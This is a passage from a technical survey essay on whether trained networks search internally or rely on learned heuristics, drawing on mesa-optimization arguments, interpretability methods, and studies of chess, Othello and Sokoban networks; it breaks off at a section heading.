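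*Clarifying mesa-optimization*, a forum post that followed, argues that researchers shouldn't expect a separate optimizer module in a transformer, for three reasons. First, the number of layers is fixed, and a network that used each layer for one step of tree search would probably do worse than one using heuristics. Second, layers don't share weights, so the network has to learn a repeated step separately in each layer that performs it. Third, networks can pack many features into the same vector as overlapping directions, which favours running many compressed rules at once. The post predicts a messy stack of heuristics, with some search-like parts, that grows gradually as models improve. It compares this to a chess grandmaster with one second to move, whose instincts come from years of slower analysis.

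The post makes a testable prediction about the knapsack problem, where the task is to pack the most valuable items without exceeding a weight limit. A standard solution fills in a table step by step, and the post predicts that a network trained on small knapsack problems won't learn this procedure. One commenter replied that a network with more layers than the weight limit might well learn it, and an author agreed that this would change their view considerably. Another commenter argued that a search step useful for many tasks could be worth learning separately in every layer. These arguments are based on architecture rather than experimental results. They make a tidy, reusable search routine unlikely in a transformer, but they are weaker evidence against a brief comparison of a few options. The post accepts that its case would need rethinking for networks with more recurrence, which reuse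 the same weights.

### A test in three parts

A narrower test can be checked one part at a time. A system searches when it chooses an action if:

1. it represents several options before it settles on one;
2. it compares them, by computing a value for each by some standard and weighing the values against each other;
3. its action depends on the comparison, so that different values would have led to a different action.

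A thermostat fails the first part because it never represents both of its options, on and off. It turns the heating on when it registers that the room is too cold, though an observer can describe this as a choice between the two.

A lookup table can hold several options and still fail the second part. Suppose the row for a chess position lists three moves and marks one as best. Reading the mark gives the move without comparing the three, because whoever filled in the table already compared them.

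An image classifier is harder to exclude because it scores every label and outputs the one with the highest score. Next-token predictors are also built to output scores, so if that counted as search, all of them would search. But the classifier doesn't evaluate its options. It computes its score for "wolf" from the ears and fur in the picture, without first representing "wolf" as a possible answer and then computing how good that answer would be. To pass the second part, a policy must compute values from options it already represents, for example from the position that each move leads to.

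The third part excludes comparisons that have no effect on the model's output. For example, a language model might work out which of three chess moves is best, because commentary in its training text often discusses this, but still output the move players choose most often.

*Interpreting Emergent Planning in Model-Free Reinforcement Learning* (Bush, Chung and colleagues, 2025) applies a similar test to a network that plays Sokoban, a puzzle in which the player pushes boxes onto targets. The test requires the agent to form plans, evaluate them by predicting their consequences, and be influenced by them when acting. It is stricter than the three-part test above about how options are evaluated. A network that compared moves by a learned estimate of their quality, without representing what would follow, would pass the three-part test but not this one.

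A network that passes the three-part test isn't necessarily a mesa-optimizer in the sense of Hubinger and colleagues either, because the standard it uses to compare options may be spread across many weights without being explicitly represented. Passing also doesn't require much computation. Even the hurried grandmaster passes if he thinks of two moves and chooses the better one. The test doesn't measure how many options a network compares or how far ahead it looks.

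### Where the comparison could take place

Suppose a policy can play A, B or C, worth 3, 7 and 5 by its own standard, and it plays B. The comparison of values could have happened in any of these locations, two of which are outside the network.

| Location | What it would look like from inside | With moves worth 3, 7 and 5 |
|---|---|---|
| Successive layers at one token position | A layer writes several options and their values into the residual stream, and later layers keep the best | One layer holds all three values, the next eliminates A, and the one after eliminates C |
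| Different positions in one forward pass | Different positions hold different options, and attention brings their values together | Three positions hold one move each, and the last position attends mostly to B |
| A recurrent state carried between steps | Rival plans are active in the state and strengthen or fade over several steps | All three moves are active at first, and B gradually suppresses the others |
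| Attention layers that fit a model to the context | An estimate of the rule behind earlier examples improves from layer to layer | The layers fit a rule to earlier moves and their results, and the rule predicts 3, 7 and 5 |
| Generated tokens | The text lists options and assesses them, and later tokens depend on that text | The model writes down the three values and then outputs B |
| Outside code that compares outputs | Each run of the network handles one option, and no activation holds the comparison | A program obtains the three values in separate runs and plays B |
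| The search that produced the training data | Features of the state lead straight to an action | A chess engine compared the moves when it labelled the data, and the network has only learned to output B |

Picking the largest of a few numbers takes very little machinery. Many networks use the function $\mathrm{ReLU}(x)$, which returns $x$ if it is positive and zero otherwise. *Inner Optimization Mechanisms in Neural Nets* points out that this is enough to select the larger of two values, for instance as

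$$\max(a,b) = a + \mathrm{ReLU}(b-a).$$

Comparing A with B gives $3 + \mathrm{ReLU}(4) = 7$, and comparing the winner with C gives $7 + \mathrm{ReLU}(-2) = 7$. This yields the best value but not the move it belongs to. The post suggests packing extra information into the numbers. If the values are 3.1, 7.2 and 5.3, where the digit after the decimal point stands for the move, the result of 7.2 identifies the second move. Comparisons can also run in parallel, so eight options need only three rounds.

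Most of the computation goes into obtaining the values. If a move is worth whatever remains after the opponent's best reply, and each move allows three replies, the network has to evaluate nine game positions and find the worst outcome for each move before it can compare 3, 7 and 5. Each step needs the result of the one before, so the steps take up successive layers. As NicholasKees and janus point out, a transformer that needs the same evaluation in several layers has to learn it separately in each. Spreading the options over token positions avoids some of this repetition, because a layer applies the same weights at every token position. With A, B and C at three token positions, one learned evaluation could score all of them at once. Latent planning, in which a language model plans in its activations without writing the plan out, would have to use layers and token positions in some such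 way.

A recurrent network can apply the same weights repeatedly. *Path Channels and Plan Extension Kernels* (Taufeeque, Tucker and colleagues, 2025) examines a Sokoban network of the same type as the one Bush and colleagues studied. The network updates its state three times before each move. Parts of the state hold, for each square of the board, the direction in which a box will leave it. The weights extend these paths step by step, forwards from the boxes and backwards from the targets. Negative values at obstacles spread back along a path and erase its last few steps, and stronger paths suppress weaker ones that conflict with them. The strength of a path's activation serves as its value, which reflects at least whether the path is blocked. The network doesn't keep a list of complete plans with a score for each. It was trained by reinforcement learning. Its recurrent state has no direct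 counterpart in an ordinary transformer, which can feed a final-layer result back to its early layers only by generating a token.

Fitting a model to the context is a different kind of search because the options are possible rules rather than moves. A network that found the rule behind the earlier examples would have the moves' values, 3, 7 and 5, but would still have to compare them.

Researchers can read generated text directly, but the third part of the test still requires an experiment. If they change the written value of B from 7 to 2 and the model still plays B, the written comparison didn't determine the move. For code that runs outside the model, they only need to read the program.

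If search happened only while the training data was being produced, the network is doing what researchers call amortized planning, which means it directly outputs the answer a slow search would have found. A grandmaster's instincts develop the same way. Judged only by its outputs, such a network can be indistinguishable from one that searches across its layers.

### What each tool can show

*Mechanistic Interpretability Needs a Logic of Inference* (2026) recommends establishing first whether a network uses the information it represents, then what role that information has, and then how the components work together. That order makes comparison the hardest part of the test to demonstrate, because comparison concerns how several represented options interact. *Understanding AI from the Inside* (Barez, Wu and colleagues, 2026) surveys the available tools, most of which address only one or two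 parts of the test.

A linear probe computes $\hat{y} = Wh + b$ from an activation $h$, with fitted $W$ and $b$. If probes can recover the values of A, B and C from a middle layer, that supports the first part of the test. But a probe may detect something that only correlates with the property. In NicholasKees and janus's example, a probe for "king safety" in a chess network may actually measure how many pieces are left. Flexible probes can also compute the answer themselves. One check is to train the same probe on randomly assigned labels and subtract its accuracy on those from its accuracy on the real ones. Bush and colleagues instead compared their probes with probes given only the board, which did much worse.

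Even a sound probe can fail to test for search if it targets only the action the policy goes on to take. Recovering B shows that the network represents its choice, but a search also has to represent A or C at some stage. The examples from Bush and colleagues are more informative because their probes picked up an appealing route that the agent later dropped for a longer one that worked. A failed probe proves little, since the network may represent its options in a form the probe can't detect.

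The logit lens applies the output head, the network's final matrix $W_U$, to intermediate layers. It computes $W_U h_\ell$ from the activation $h_\ell$ at layer $\ell$, which gives the scores the network would output if it stopped there. Seeing A, B and C at layer 20 and only B at layer 30 would fit a search and an ordinary classifier gradually narrowing to one label equally well. Early layers may also use a format that the output head doesn't decode correctly. The tuned lens corrects for this with a learned adjustment for each layer, but training that adjustment to match the final output can hide the steps in between.

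The Jacobian lens, also from 2026, measures how small changes in an activation affect the final layer at the same and later positions, averaged over many prompts. It can therefore show words that an activation makes more likely later in the text, even if they won't come next. In Claude Sonnet 4.5, it is most informative between about 38% and 92% of the way through the layers. Its output is single tokens, so an option without a one-token name is hard to recognise. All three lenses mainly help show whether a network represents several options.

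Activation patching can test the other two parts. If $S$ is the set of patched components and $M$ is a chosen quantity of the output, the effect of the patch is

$$s_S(x) = M(f(x)) - M(f(x_{[S \leftarrow \tilde h]})).$$

Here $f(x)$ is the normal run and $\tilde h$ is the replacement activation. Let $M$ be the score for B minus the score for C, and suppose for simplicity that scores equal values, so $M = 7 - 5 = 2$. Suppose we replace the activation thought to hold B's value with the same activation from a run in which B is worth only 4. If the hypothesis is right, $M$ falls to −1, an effect of 3, and the network switches to C. If B is worth 6 in the other run, the network should stay with B. Raising C's value to 8 while leaving B's at 7 should also make it switch.

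If the action switches exactly where the values cross, that is good evidence that it depends on them. It doesn't show a search, because patching C's final output score would have the same effect in any classifier. Researchers also have to patch the representation of where C leads and check that C's value changes with it.

Ablation removes information, typically by setting activations to zero or to their average. If the behaviour gets worse, the removed components were necessary for it. To test whether a set of components is sufficient, researchers disable everything else and see how much of the behaviour remains. According to Barez and colleagues, a circuit (a set of components that together produce a behaviour) typically explains 60 to 80% of the variation in it. Ablation can also test a probe's finding by removing only the direction $w$ that the probe uses:

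$$\tilde h = h - \frac{h^\top w}{\lVert w \rVert^2}\,w.$$

If performance drops, the network was using information along that direction. If it doesn't, the network may hold a second copy elsewhere.

The Sokoban network holds its plans in 59 channels of its state, called path channels. When Taufeeque and colleagues erased what these channels had carried over from the previous step, the share of puzzles the network solved fell by 57.6%. Erasing 37 other channels lowered it by 10.5%, while erasing 37 randomly chosen path channels lowered it by 41.3%, so the number of channels doesn't explain the difference. They also tried to change the agent's next action by rewriting the channels for box movements, and succeeded in 86.3% of cases. Both results show that the agent acts on its stored plan, but not that it compared plans, since erasing a finished plan would do the same damage. The evidence for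 comparison comes from the weights that make one path suppress another.

Sparse feature circuits are meant to show such interactions in transformers. Circuit Tracer replaces the feed-forward parts of a network with an approximation built from many features, only a few of which are active at a time. For a given prompt, it draws a graph of the active features and how strongly each affects the others. If the network were searching, the graph might show a feature for "B wins a piece" that strengthens "play B" and a feature for "C loses the queen" that weakens "play C". This would be preliminary evidence for the second part of the test, but patching in the original network would have to confirm it because the graph describes an approximation. Circuit Tracer also holds the attention patterns fixed when it computes these effects. If the network compared its options by attending to the position that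 holds the best one, B, the graph would show B's information arriving at the last position but not why the network attended to B's position.

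## The view that the network holds heuristics and the search stays outside

One view is that a trained policy holds a very large number of heuristics, learned rules that go from features of the present state to an action, and applies them without comparing alternatives. Any search happens outside the network, either in the process that produced the training data or in code that uses the network's outputs. A forum post, *The Heuristics Hypothesis*, presents a general version of this view. It defines a heuristic as a local, simple function learned from data, such as a lookup or a piece of arithmetic, and proposes that networks generalise by combining heuristics in ways that don't appear in the training data.

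A chess example shows how a rule can replace a search. Suppose a rook can give check to a king that is shut in behind its own pawns. An engine confirms that this is checkmate by making the move and trying every reply. A rule can identify the checkmate from the position alone: the king is on its back rank behind its own pawns, the rook has a clear line to it, and no defender can capture the rook or block the check. This rule covers a huge number of positions. Exceptions need further rules, but a network with hundreds of millions of parameters can store many.

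A rule saves more computation the deeper the search it replaces, because applying it always takes one forward pass. With about 30 legal moves in each position, looking two moves ahead (one by each player) means examining about 900 positions, and looking three ahead means about 27,000. A compact rule may not exist for every position, so if this view is right, the network should usually play well but play badly in some positions.

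### Learning from a search engine's answers

Amortized planning puts this into practice by using an engine's search only to label the training data. *Amortized Planning with Large-Scale Transformers* (Ruoss, Delétang and colleagues, 2024) reports the largest test, which uses ChessBench, a data set built from 10 million Lichess games. Stockfish 16, a very strong engine that searches, spent 50 milliseconds scoring each legal move in each position. This produced 15.3 billion scores for about 530 million positions, which would have taken about 24 years without parallel computing.

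Each score is a percentage chance of winning. Stockfish measures an advantage $c$ in hundredths of a pawn, which a standard formula converts:

$$\text{win\%} = \frac{100}{1 + e^{-0.00368\,c}}.$$

An advantage of one pawn gives a win percentage of 59%, and an advantage of three gives 75%. The researchers divided the range from 0 to 100% into 128 bins and trained transformers to predict the right bin, much as a language model predicts a token. The input was a text description of the current position, with almost no game history. The labels contained no future moves, unlike those for chess networks trained by diffusion to predict future moves.

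The largest network had 270 million parameters in 16 layers, or one for every 57 scores, so it could not have stored the scores as a table. It matched every move of the solution in 95.4% of 10,000 puzzles, although only 1.33% of the starting positions were in the training data. It reached an Elo rating of 2895 in fast (blitz) games against humans on Lichess.

Against bots, the same network was rated only 2299. *Beyond Search-Imitation* (Miłosz, Duch and Grabowski, 2026) avoids the label "grandmaster" for such networks because the evidence comes from online blitz and engine games, and nobody has tested them at classical time controls. The player also had a little help from Stockfish's search, which chose among the network's five best moves when all five scored above 99% and Stockfish agreed. Ruoss and colleagues added this because they had labelled every forced mate 100%, which gave the network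 no basis for preferring a mate in three to a mate in five, and it sometimes switched between plans. Since the labels explain that flaw, it is little evidence about the algorithm inside the network.

The network was also weaker than its teacher. In a tournament among the programs, Stockfish with the labelling time limit rated 2711 and the network 2299, a gap at which the standard Elo formula predicts that the network would score about 9%. Ratings rose with network size, but with diminishing returns, from 2025 at 9 million parameters to 2259 at 136 million and 2299 at 270 million. Giving Stockfish ten times as long to label each move did not improve a small network's puzzle accuracy, which suggests that the network was the bottleneck. Strong human players who reviewed the largest network's games found that most of its losses to bots each came from a single tactical blunder. Either rules with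 gaps or an internal search too shallow to reach the refutation would produce such blunders.

Ruoss and colleagues also varied the number of layers while keeping the number of parameters fixed. Puzzle accuracy was 79.5% with 8 layers, 81.3% with 16 and 79.5% with 32. If the network ran one step of a search per layer, extra layers could have let it look further ahead, but 32 layers did no better than 8. However, the deeper networks had narrower layers, which may have cancelled any benefit from depth.

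### Where ChessBench compares the moves

Ruoss and colleagues trained networks on three targets, which require different amounts of work from code outside the network. The results below are for networks of 9 million parameters. Ratings are relative to behavioural cloning, which is set at zero.

| Training target | What one run of the network gives | What the outside code does | Puzzles solved | Rating, same number of games | Rating, same number of labels |
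|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Behavioural cloning: Stockfish's best move | A probability for every move | Plays the likeliest legal move | 65.7% | 0 | 0 |
| State value: the chance of winning from a position | A score for one position | Makes each legal move, gets a score for the resulting position and picks the worst one for the opponent | 77.5% | +257 | +264 |
| Action value: the chance of winning after a move | A score for one move | Gets a score for each legal move and picks the highest | 83.3% | +492 | +252 |

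The same games yield about 30 times as many action values as state values, because each position has about 30 legal moves. When each target had 40 million labels, action values no longer had an advantage over state values. Both still beat behavioural cloning by about 250 Elo points, which corresponds to scoring about 81% against it.

The rating of 2895 belongs to an action-value network. To choose among 30 legal moves, the program runs the network on 30 inputs and compares the results. Together, the network and the program pass the three-part test for search. The search is one move deep and runs in a line of ordinary code. Each evaluation only estimates how good one move is, though an accurate estimate has to reflect what Stockfish found many moves ahead.

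Behavioural cloning has no such help, so if the network compares moves at all, it must do so within one forward pass. Its lower rating might mean that it compares them poorly or not at all. Ruoss and colleagues think it more likely that the gap comes from the training labels, which give only the best move and discard Stockfish's evaluations of the others. They suspect that training on the engine's full distribution over moves would close most of the gap.

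Two other chess programs show a similar difference. AlphaZero and Leela Chess Zero learned by playing against themselves with a tree search, and each has a policy output that proposes moves and a value output that scores positions. AlphaZero's policy output alone solved 56.1% of the puzzles. Scoring the position after each legal move with its value output and picking the best move solved 82.0%. For Leela the figures were 88.6% and 95.9%. If the policy output already reflected a good comparison of the positions one move ahead, making that comparison outside the network should have added little. But the outside comparison uses many more evaluations of the network, and the two outputs had different training targets, so the gain doesn't prove that the policy output reflected no such comparison.

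### Local rules in Othello networks

Chess ratings measure only the quality of moves, so researchers have looked inside smaller networks trained on Othello to see whether a network works by rules. In Othello, two players take turns placing discs on an 8-by-8 board. Each move must trap a line of the opponent's discs between the new disc and another of the player's own, and the trapped discs then change colour.

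Li, Hopkins and colleagues (2022), in *Emergent World Representations*, trained an eight-layer transformer on 20 million games of random legal moves. Its input was only the list of squares played, without the board or the rules. The network's most likely next move was illegal in 0.01% of cases, compared with 93.29% before training. Memorised games can't explain this, because the error rate on ordinary test games was still only 0.02% when the researchers removed from the training data every game that began with a particular one of the four possible opening moves.

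They then trained probes to recover the contents of each square from the activations. Linear probes were wrong for at least 20% of squares, but probes with one hidden layer got as low as 1.7%, against about 26% on an untrained network. To check that the network used this information, they adjusted the activations step by step until the probe reported a changed disc:

$$x' = x - \alpha\,\frac{\partial \mathcal{L}(p(x), B')}{\partial x}.$$

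Here $x$ is the activation, $p(x)$ is the probe's reading of the board, $B'$ is the altered board, $\mathcal{L}$ is the probe's loss and $\alpha$ sets the step size. They repeated the adjustment in each later layer because information from before the change would otherwise have re-entered. The predicted moves shifted towards moves that are legal on the altered board. The network therefore computes a board and uses it, although it was not explicitly trained to do so.

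Later work found that linear probes recover the board with over 99% accuracy from the end of the fourth layer if they classify discs as "mine" or "yours" for the player about to move, instead of black or white. In *Revisiting the Othello World Model Hypothesis*, Yuan and Søgaard (2025) trained seven language models, including Mistral, LLaMA-2 and Qwen2.5, on the game and found that all of them learned the layout of the board.

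The heuristics view depends more on how the network computes the board and the legal moves. One earlier analysis found a neuron that roughly follows this rule: if the last move was A4, and B4 and C4 hold discs, mark B4, C4 and D4 as the opponent's. The rule is a good guess but can be wrong, because a different line may have made A4 legal. *Automatically Finding Rule-Based Neurons in OthelloGPT* (Singh, Wen and colleagues, 2025) looked for such rules by fitting a decision tree to each neuron, which predicts the neuron's activity from the board in at most four yes-or-no questions. In layer 5, the trees explained more than 70% of the variance in activity for 913 of 2,048 neurons. A typical rule is "this square is empty, the next one along the diagonal is theirs, and the one after that is mine", which makes a move on the first square legal.

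Replacing these neurons with their decision trees left the accuracy of the predicted moves high, while deleting them lowered it sharply. Singh and colleagues also switched off only the neurons for one pattern that makes a square legal. For squares away from the centre, this lowered the square's probability by 0.062 on average where that pattern applied, and by 0.031 where a different pattern made the square legal. The probability fell below 1% of its original value in 7.7% of the first group of cases and 0.8% of the second. The rules matter, but the network usually has other ways to reach the same answer. More than half of the neurons in layer 5 don't fit a short rule, and some known circuits, which track how discs change sides, don't work by such rules.

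The network's errors also suggest that it uses approximate rules. In *From States to Dynamics* by Cao, Hindupur and Ba (2026), the total probability the network gives to illegal moves rises during the game, reaching 7.1% at move 58. The paper also cites a finding about a network trained on championship games, which may accept a move after one opening and reject it after another that leads to the same board. That network's answer depends on the order of moves, which would not affect a program that first worked out the board.

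This is direct evidence that a network can predict moves accurately while relying heavily on local rules. It is weaker evidence about planning, because the Othello networks were trained on random legal moves. That training does not reward good moves over bad ones, and whether a move is legal depends only on the current board, so searching ahead would not have improved their predictions.

### Unfamiliar positions

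Heuristics tuned to ordinary games should fail where the usual patterns no longer hold. A search that follows the rules of the game should cope better, as long as it can still judge the positions it reaches. Chess960 can test this because it shuffles the starting order of the pieces behind the pawns, which makes memorised openings useless. On Lichess, the 9-million-parameter ChessBench network's rating dropped from 2054 in normal chess to 1539 in Chess960. This was an action-value network, so its program still compared the scores of all the legal moves, but the comparison couldn't make up for poor scores.

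Mészáros, Reizinger and Huszár (2025), in *Out-of-Distribution Tests Reveal Compositionality in Chess Transformers*, ran a wider set of tests on a 270-million-parameter network. They trained it by behavioural cloning on ChessBench and did not restrict it to legal moves. Before training, they removed every position in which a player had more pieces of one kind than at the start of the game, such as three white queens, or had two bishops on squares of the same colour.

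The network's moves were always legal in familiar test positions, and over 96% were legal in nearly all the unfamiliar sets. Even on artificial boards with up to 15 white knights, 90.2% were legal. We would expect this from a network that had learned local rules, since a knight moves the same way however many others are on the board. The network found the whole solution to 54.7% of puzzles with the excluded combinations of pieces, compared with 58.8% of ordinary puzzles. It agreed with Stockfish much less often on the boards full of knights, choosing the engine's first choice only 2% of the time and one of its top ten 13.8% of the time. Many moves may win with so much extra material, so these figures probably understate how well the network played.

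Full games give a clearer measure. In normal chess, the network rated 115 points above Stockfish at skill level 2, a deliberately weakened setting. In Chess960, it rated 124 points below the same opponent. Each Chess960 game in this tournament began with ten moves per side chosen by full-strength Stockfish, so the drop in strength wasn't confined to the opening. But against the mixture of people and bots on Lichess, the network had about the same rating in both games (1571 in Chess960 and 1550 in normal chess). Mészáros and colleagues suggest this is because humans also rely on familiar patterns and get weaker in Chess960, while Stockfish searches the same way in both games.

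The network also played Horde, in which White has 36 pawns and no king, and Black wins by capturing everything. It came last in that tournament but won 76 of 250 games as Black, even though checkmate, the goal in the games it had learned from, was impossible. A rule such as "capture undefended pieces" would still be useful without a king to checkmate.

Heuristics alone predict the broad pattern, in which legal play carries over but strategy does so only in part. But a network that searched internally and scored positions with a learned evaluation could show the same pattern, because its evaluation would also be unreliable in Horde. These tests are therefore stronger evidence against an exact internal search than against a rough one.

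### Beyond imitating the search

Miłosz and colleagues started from a stronger network, a transformer that Leela's developers had trained to reproduce the results of a tree search. It chooses a move in a single forward pass. They trained it further by reinforcement learning on games against itself, again without search. Their training signal for a move from position $s$ to position $s'$ is

$$A = (1 - v(s')) - v(s),$$

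where $v$ is the network's estimate of the score for the player to move, with 1 for a win and 0.5 for a draw. If a player expects 0.50 before a move and the opponent expects 0.40 after it, the signal is +0.10 and the move becomes more likely. A penalty discouraged the network from dropping moves to which the original had given substantial probability.

After 2,000 training steps, accuracy on 100,000 puzzles rose from 93.9% to 94.9%, and accuracy on forced mates in four rose from 77% to 81%. The best version gained about 17 rating points, with a margin of error of about 8. The researchers caution that they picked this version from many, which inflates the measured gain.

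The original network's accuracy fell as mates got longer, from 99.9% on mates in one to 92.6% on mates in three and 58.0% on mates in five. Longer solutions leave more chances for error, but that doesn't explain the whole decline. If a mate in five becomes an average mate in four after the first move, and the network solves 77.2% of those, then it finds the first move about 75% of the time ($58.0/77.2$). The corresponding figure for mates in three is 94%. A network that relies on rules would show such a decline, because a longer mate depends on more exact details of the position, but so would a network that searches with a fixed number of layers.

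The extra training corrected only near misses. The original network chose wrongly in 6,840 puzzle positions, and the retrained network corrected 1,595 of these. It corrected about 41% of the cases where the original gave the right move a probability above 0.3, and none of the 390 where that probability was below 0.05. This pattern fits the idea that training re-weighted existing rules without creating a new ability to work out moves. The pattern also follows from the training method, since reinforcement learning can only reward moves that the network tries.

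In five of six corrected positions examined more closely, the original network's value estimates favoured the position after the winning move over the one after the move it had played. A policy that compared the positions using these estimates would have chosen the winning move, so in these cases either the single forward pass made no such comparison or the result didn't determine the move. Six selected examples can't show how common this is.

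The team also trained a version directly on puzzle solutions. Its puzzle accuracy rose to 96.8%, but its rating fell by 258 points and it won 169 of 1,000 games against the original. A better general search should have helped in ordinary games too, so the puzzle gain probably came from something narrower. Miłosz and colleagues attribute the rating loss to training on a fixed set of positions unlike those the network reaches in its own games. Such training could have damaged either rules or a search.

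### Inferring the algorithm from the play

The main objection to the heuristics view is that strong play doesn't show which algorithm produced it. "Searchless" means that no program around the network explores lines of play. The network might still compare a few continuations within its layers, and 95.4% on the puzzles is compatible with either account. Weak play doesn't identify the algorithm either, because a search can fail through bad evaluation. *Evidence of Learned Look-Ahead in a Chess-Playing Neural Network*, by Jenner, Kapur and colleagues, reports that an earlier network from the Leela project had representations of future moves that affected its output, so that network may not rely only on rules about the present position.

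A defender of the view can reply that anyone who claims the network searches bears the burden of proof. Researchers have found local rules by inspecting Othello networks directly, and chess networks fail roughly where such rules would fail. Comparing moves outside the network also improves play a good deal, which would be surprising if the network already compared them well. The defender can therefore argue that rules are the better default explanation for any network that nobody has shown to compare moves internally.

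The reply works only if the definition of "heuristic" excludes something. The function $\mathrm{ReLU}(b-a)$, which helps select the larger of two values, is simple arithmetic, so it counts as a heuristic by the definition in *The Heuristics Hypothesis*. Yet a whole search could consist of such functions, and the post allows that language models may still do some form of search. Similarly, if an Othello network repeats one exact legality check for every square and direction, each neuron looks like a separate local rule, but together the neurons carry out one short algorithm in parallel.

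The view becomes testable if it denies that the network computes a move's value from a representation of where the move leads. Activation patching could then refute the view for a given network.

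## The view that search forms inside the network

The opposing view holds that gradient descent can produce an internal search without anyone designing it. The network would represent where several moves lead and choose between them on that basis. The arguments for expecting this predate most of the evidence.

Training a network to predict the next token doesn't by itself keep its computation simple. Eliezer Yudkowsky, a writer on AI risk, makes this point in *GPTs are Predictors, not Imitators* (2023) with texts that are harder to predict than to write. Suppose a web page lists the product of two large primes, followed by the primes. The person who wrote it only had to pick two primes and multiply them, but a network that reads from left to right sees the product first and would have to factor it to predict the primes. The loss would reward a network that could do this. Real networks can't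 factor large numbers, though, so an objective can also reward an algorithm that training never finds.

Much of the data comes from people and programs that plan, and doing the same planning may be the way to predict their moves with the least computation. Hubinger and colleagues add that a network able to model someone else's planning could reuse that machinery to plan for itself. *Why GPT wants to mesa-optimize*, a forum post from 2020, applies a similar argument to ordinary text. The next word often depends on where the sentence is going, so a network that worked out possible continuations could predict it better. However, a predictor needs only the planner's next move. If a strong player calculates six moves ahead and chooses the move that a familiar pattern suggests, recognising the pattern predicts that move with less computation. Human players also overlook winning moves, so a network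 that calculated perfectly would still have to predict which ones they miss.

Search can also be compact. On an open Sokoban board of 8 by 8 squares, there are about 17 trillion ways to arrange four boxes, four targets and the player, even before adding walls. No network could store a move for each. A rule for what one push does needs only a few weights, and a procedure that applies it repeatedly also works on boards that never appeared in training. Hubinger and colleagues argue that training tends to favour such compressed policies. But local rules are compact too, as the Othello networks show, so a preference for compact policies need not produce search. Training also rewards only performance on the training data, so gradient descent doesn't favour a search for doing better elsewhere. Hubinger and colleagues also note that pressure to answer quickly works against search, and a fixed number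 of layers imposes that pressure on every answer.

These arguments make internal search plausible, but only inspection can show whether a given network has it. Most of the inspection work has studied one chess network and one kind of Sokoban agent.

### What Leela's network learns to predict

The chess network comes from Leela Chess Zero. Sandmann, Lapuschkin and Samek (2025), in *The Algorithm Is Not the Behavior*, describe how the engine's tree search guides the network's training. Before each move in a game against itself, the engine explores one line of play after another. At every position along a line, it follows the move with the highest value of

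$$Q + c\,P\,\frac{\sqrt{N_{\text{all}}}}{1 + N}.$$

Here $Q$ is the average result found so far below the move, $P$ is the probability the network's policy gives the move, $N$ is the number of visits to the move, $N_{\text{all}}$ is the number of visits to all moves in the position, and $c$ sets the weight of the second term. Suppose $c = 2$ and the search has made 100 visits. A quiet move with $P = 0.6$, 80 visits and $Q = 0.10$ scores 0.25. A sacrifice with $P = 0.05$, three visits and $Q = 0.30$ scores 0.55, so the search visits it next and can correct the network's preference for the quiet move.

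The policy output learns to match the search's visit counts through a cross-entropy loss. If 800 visits are split among three moves as 600, 150 and 50, the target probabilities are 75%, 19% and 6%. The value output learns to predict the result of the game.

Leela's network therefore predicts the result of a search rather than text. Its input is the whole board, so it doesn't have to reconstruct the position from a list of moves. According to Jenner and colleagues, the version researchers have studied learned from searches by an earlier model. Like ChessBench's networks, it learned from answers that an outside search had already found, so it could be doing amortized planning with no look-ahead of its own.

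The network has 15 layers and roughly 100 million parameters. Each of the 64 squares has its own token position and can attend to every other square, whereas a language model attends only to earlier positions. The score for a move depends only on the final vectors at the square where the piece starts and the square where it lands.

### Traces of the third move

Jenner and colleagues guessed that the network stores information about future moves at the squares those moves involve. In one of their puzzles, White puts a knight on g6, a black pawn has to capture it, and White's rook then gives checkmate on h4, which is the third move when each player's turn counts as one. If the network looks ahead, the vector at h4 should affect whether it plays the knight to g6.

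They started with 900,000 Lichess puzzles that each have a single winning first move and a best line of at least three moves. They dropped every puzzle that the full Leela network failed and every puzzle that a smaller, weaker one could solve, since rules of thumb might be enough for those. About 22,500 remained. The results therefore describe hard tactical positions that the network plays correctly, not chess positions in general.

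For activation patching, they made a small change to each position, such as removing one piece. They chose changes that strongly affected the full network's move but hardly affected the weaker network's. They then ran the full network on the original position and replaced the vector at one square in one layer with the corresponding vector from the changed position. They measured the effect as the drop in the log odds of the right move, $\ln\frac{p}{1-p}$, where $p$ is the probability the network assigns to that move.

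As one would expect, patching the changed square had the largest effect in early layers, and patching the square where the first move lands had the largest effect in late layers. In between, patching the landing square of the third move also had an unusually large effect. In layer 10, it lowered the log odds by 1.88 on average, which would take a move from 50% to 13%. Patching the most influential of the 61 remaining squares in each puzzle lowered the log odds by 0.55 on average, enough to go from 50% to 37%. Patching the landing square of the opponent's reply had no similar effect. Jenner and colleagues are unsure why, but suggest that the reply may usually be obvious in these puzzles.

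They next looked for the route this information takes to the first move. Each layer has 24 attention heads working in parallel, and each head has a 64 × 64 table of weights for how much information one square takes from another. When they patched the heads one at a time, head 12 in layer 12 (L12H12) had by far the largest effect. In 29.8% of puzzles, the largest of its 4,096 weights was the one that brings information from the third move's landing square to the first move's. Setting this one weight to zero lowered the log odds by more than 1.5 in over 10% of puzzles, which would take a move from 50% to 18% or less. Setting the head's other 4,095 weights to zero together had a much smaller effect. The intervention is very precise, since it changes only one of the roughly 1.5 million attention weights the network uses for each position. But the effect was that large in only a little over a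 tenth of the puzzles, so this link can't be the main route in most of them.

Other heads seem to help compute the consequences of the third move. Jenner and colleagues identified 22 heads whose attention follows knight moves, 27 for bishops and 29 for rooks. In puzzles that continue beyond the third move, they blocked the heads for the type of piece making that move from carrying information out of its landing square, except back to its starting square. The log odds fell by at least 1.5 in 60% of these puzzles. Doing the same to heads for other pieces, or at a random square, made little difference.

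Finally, they trained a probe to find the third move's landing square $t_3$ from the first move's landing square $t_1$:

$$\Pr(t_3 = y \mid t_1) = \mathrm{softmax}_y\left(h_y^\top U^\top V h_{t_1} + c\right).$$

The probe scores each square $y$ using its vector $h_y$, the vector at $t_1$, learned matrices $U$ and $V$, and a learned constant $c$. The softmax turns the scores into probabilities. After layer 12, the probe was right in 92% of puzzles, compared with 15% on an untrained copy of the network.

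A defender of heuristics could accept all these measurements but deny that they show the network considering future moves. The network might have learned a rule that a knight sacrifice on g6 works when a rook can reach h4 and the king has no escape. This rule describes only the present board, but applying it would require information from h4, so patching h4 would disrupt it. The heads that follow piece movements are harder to explain this way, because blocking them removes information about what a piece would do from a square it hasn't reached yet. Even so, Jenner and colleagues claim only that the network looks ahead along a single line, not that it searches. They didn't test whether it compares several lines, and they don't have a description of its algorithm.

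### Longer lines and rival moves

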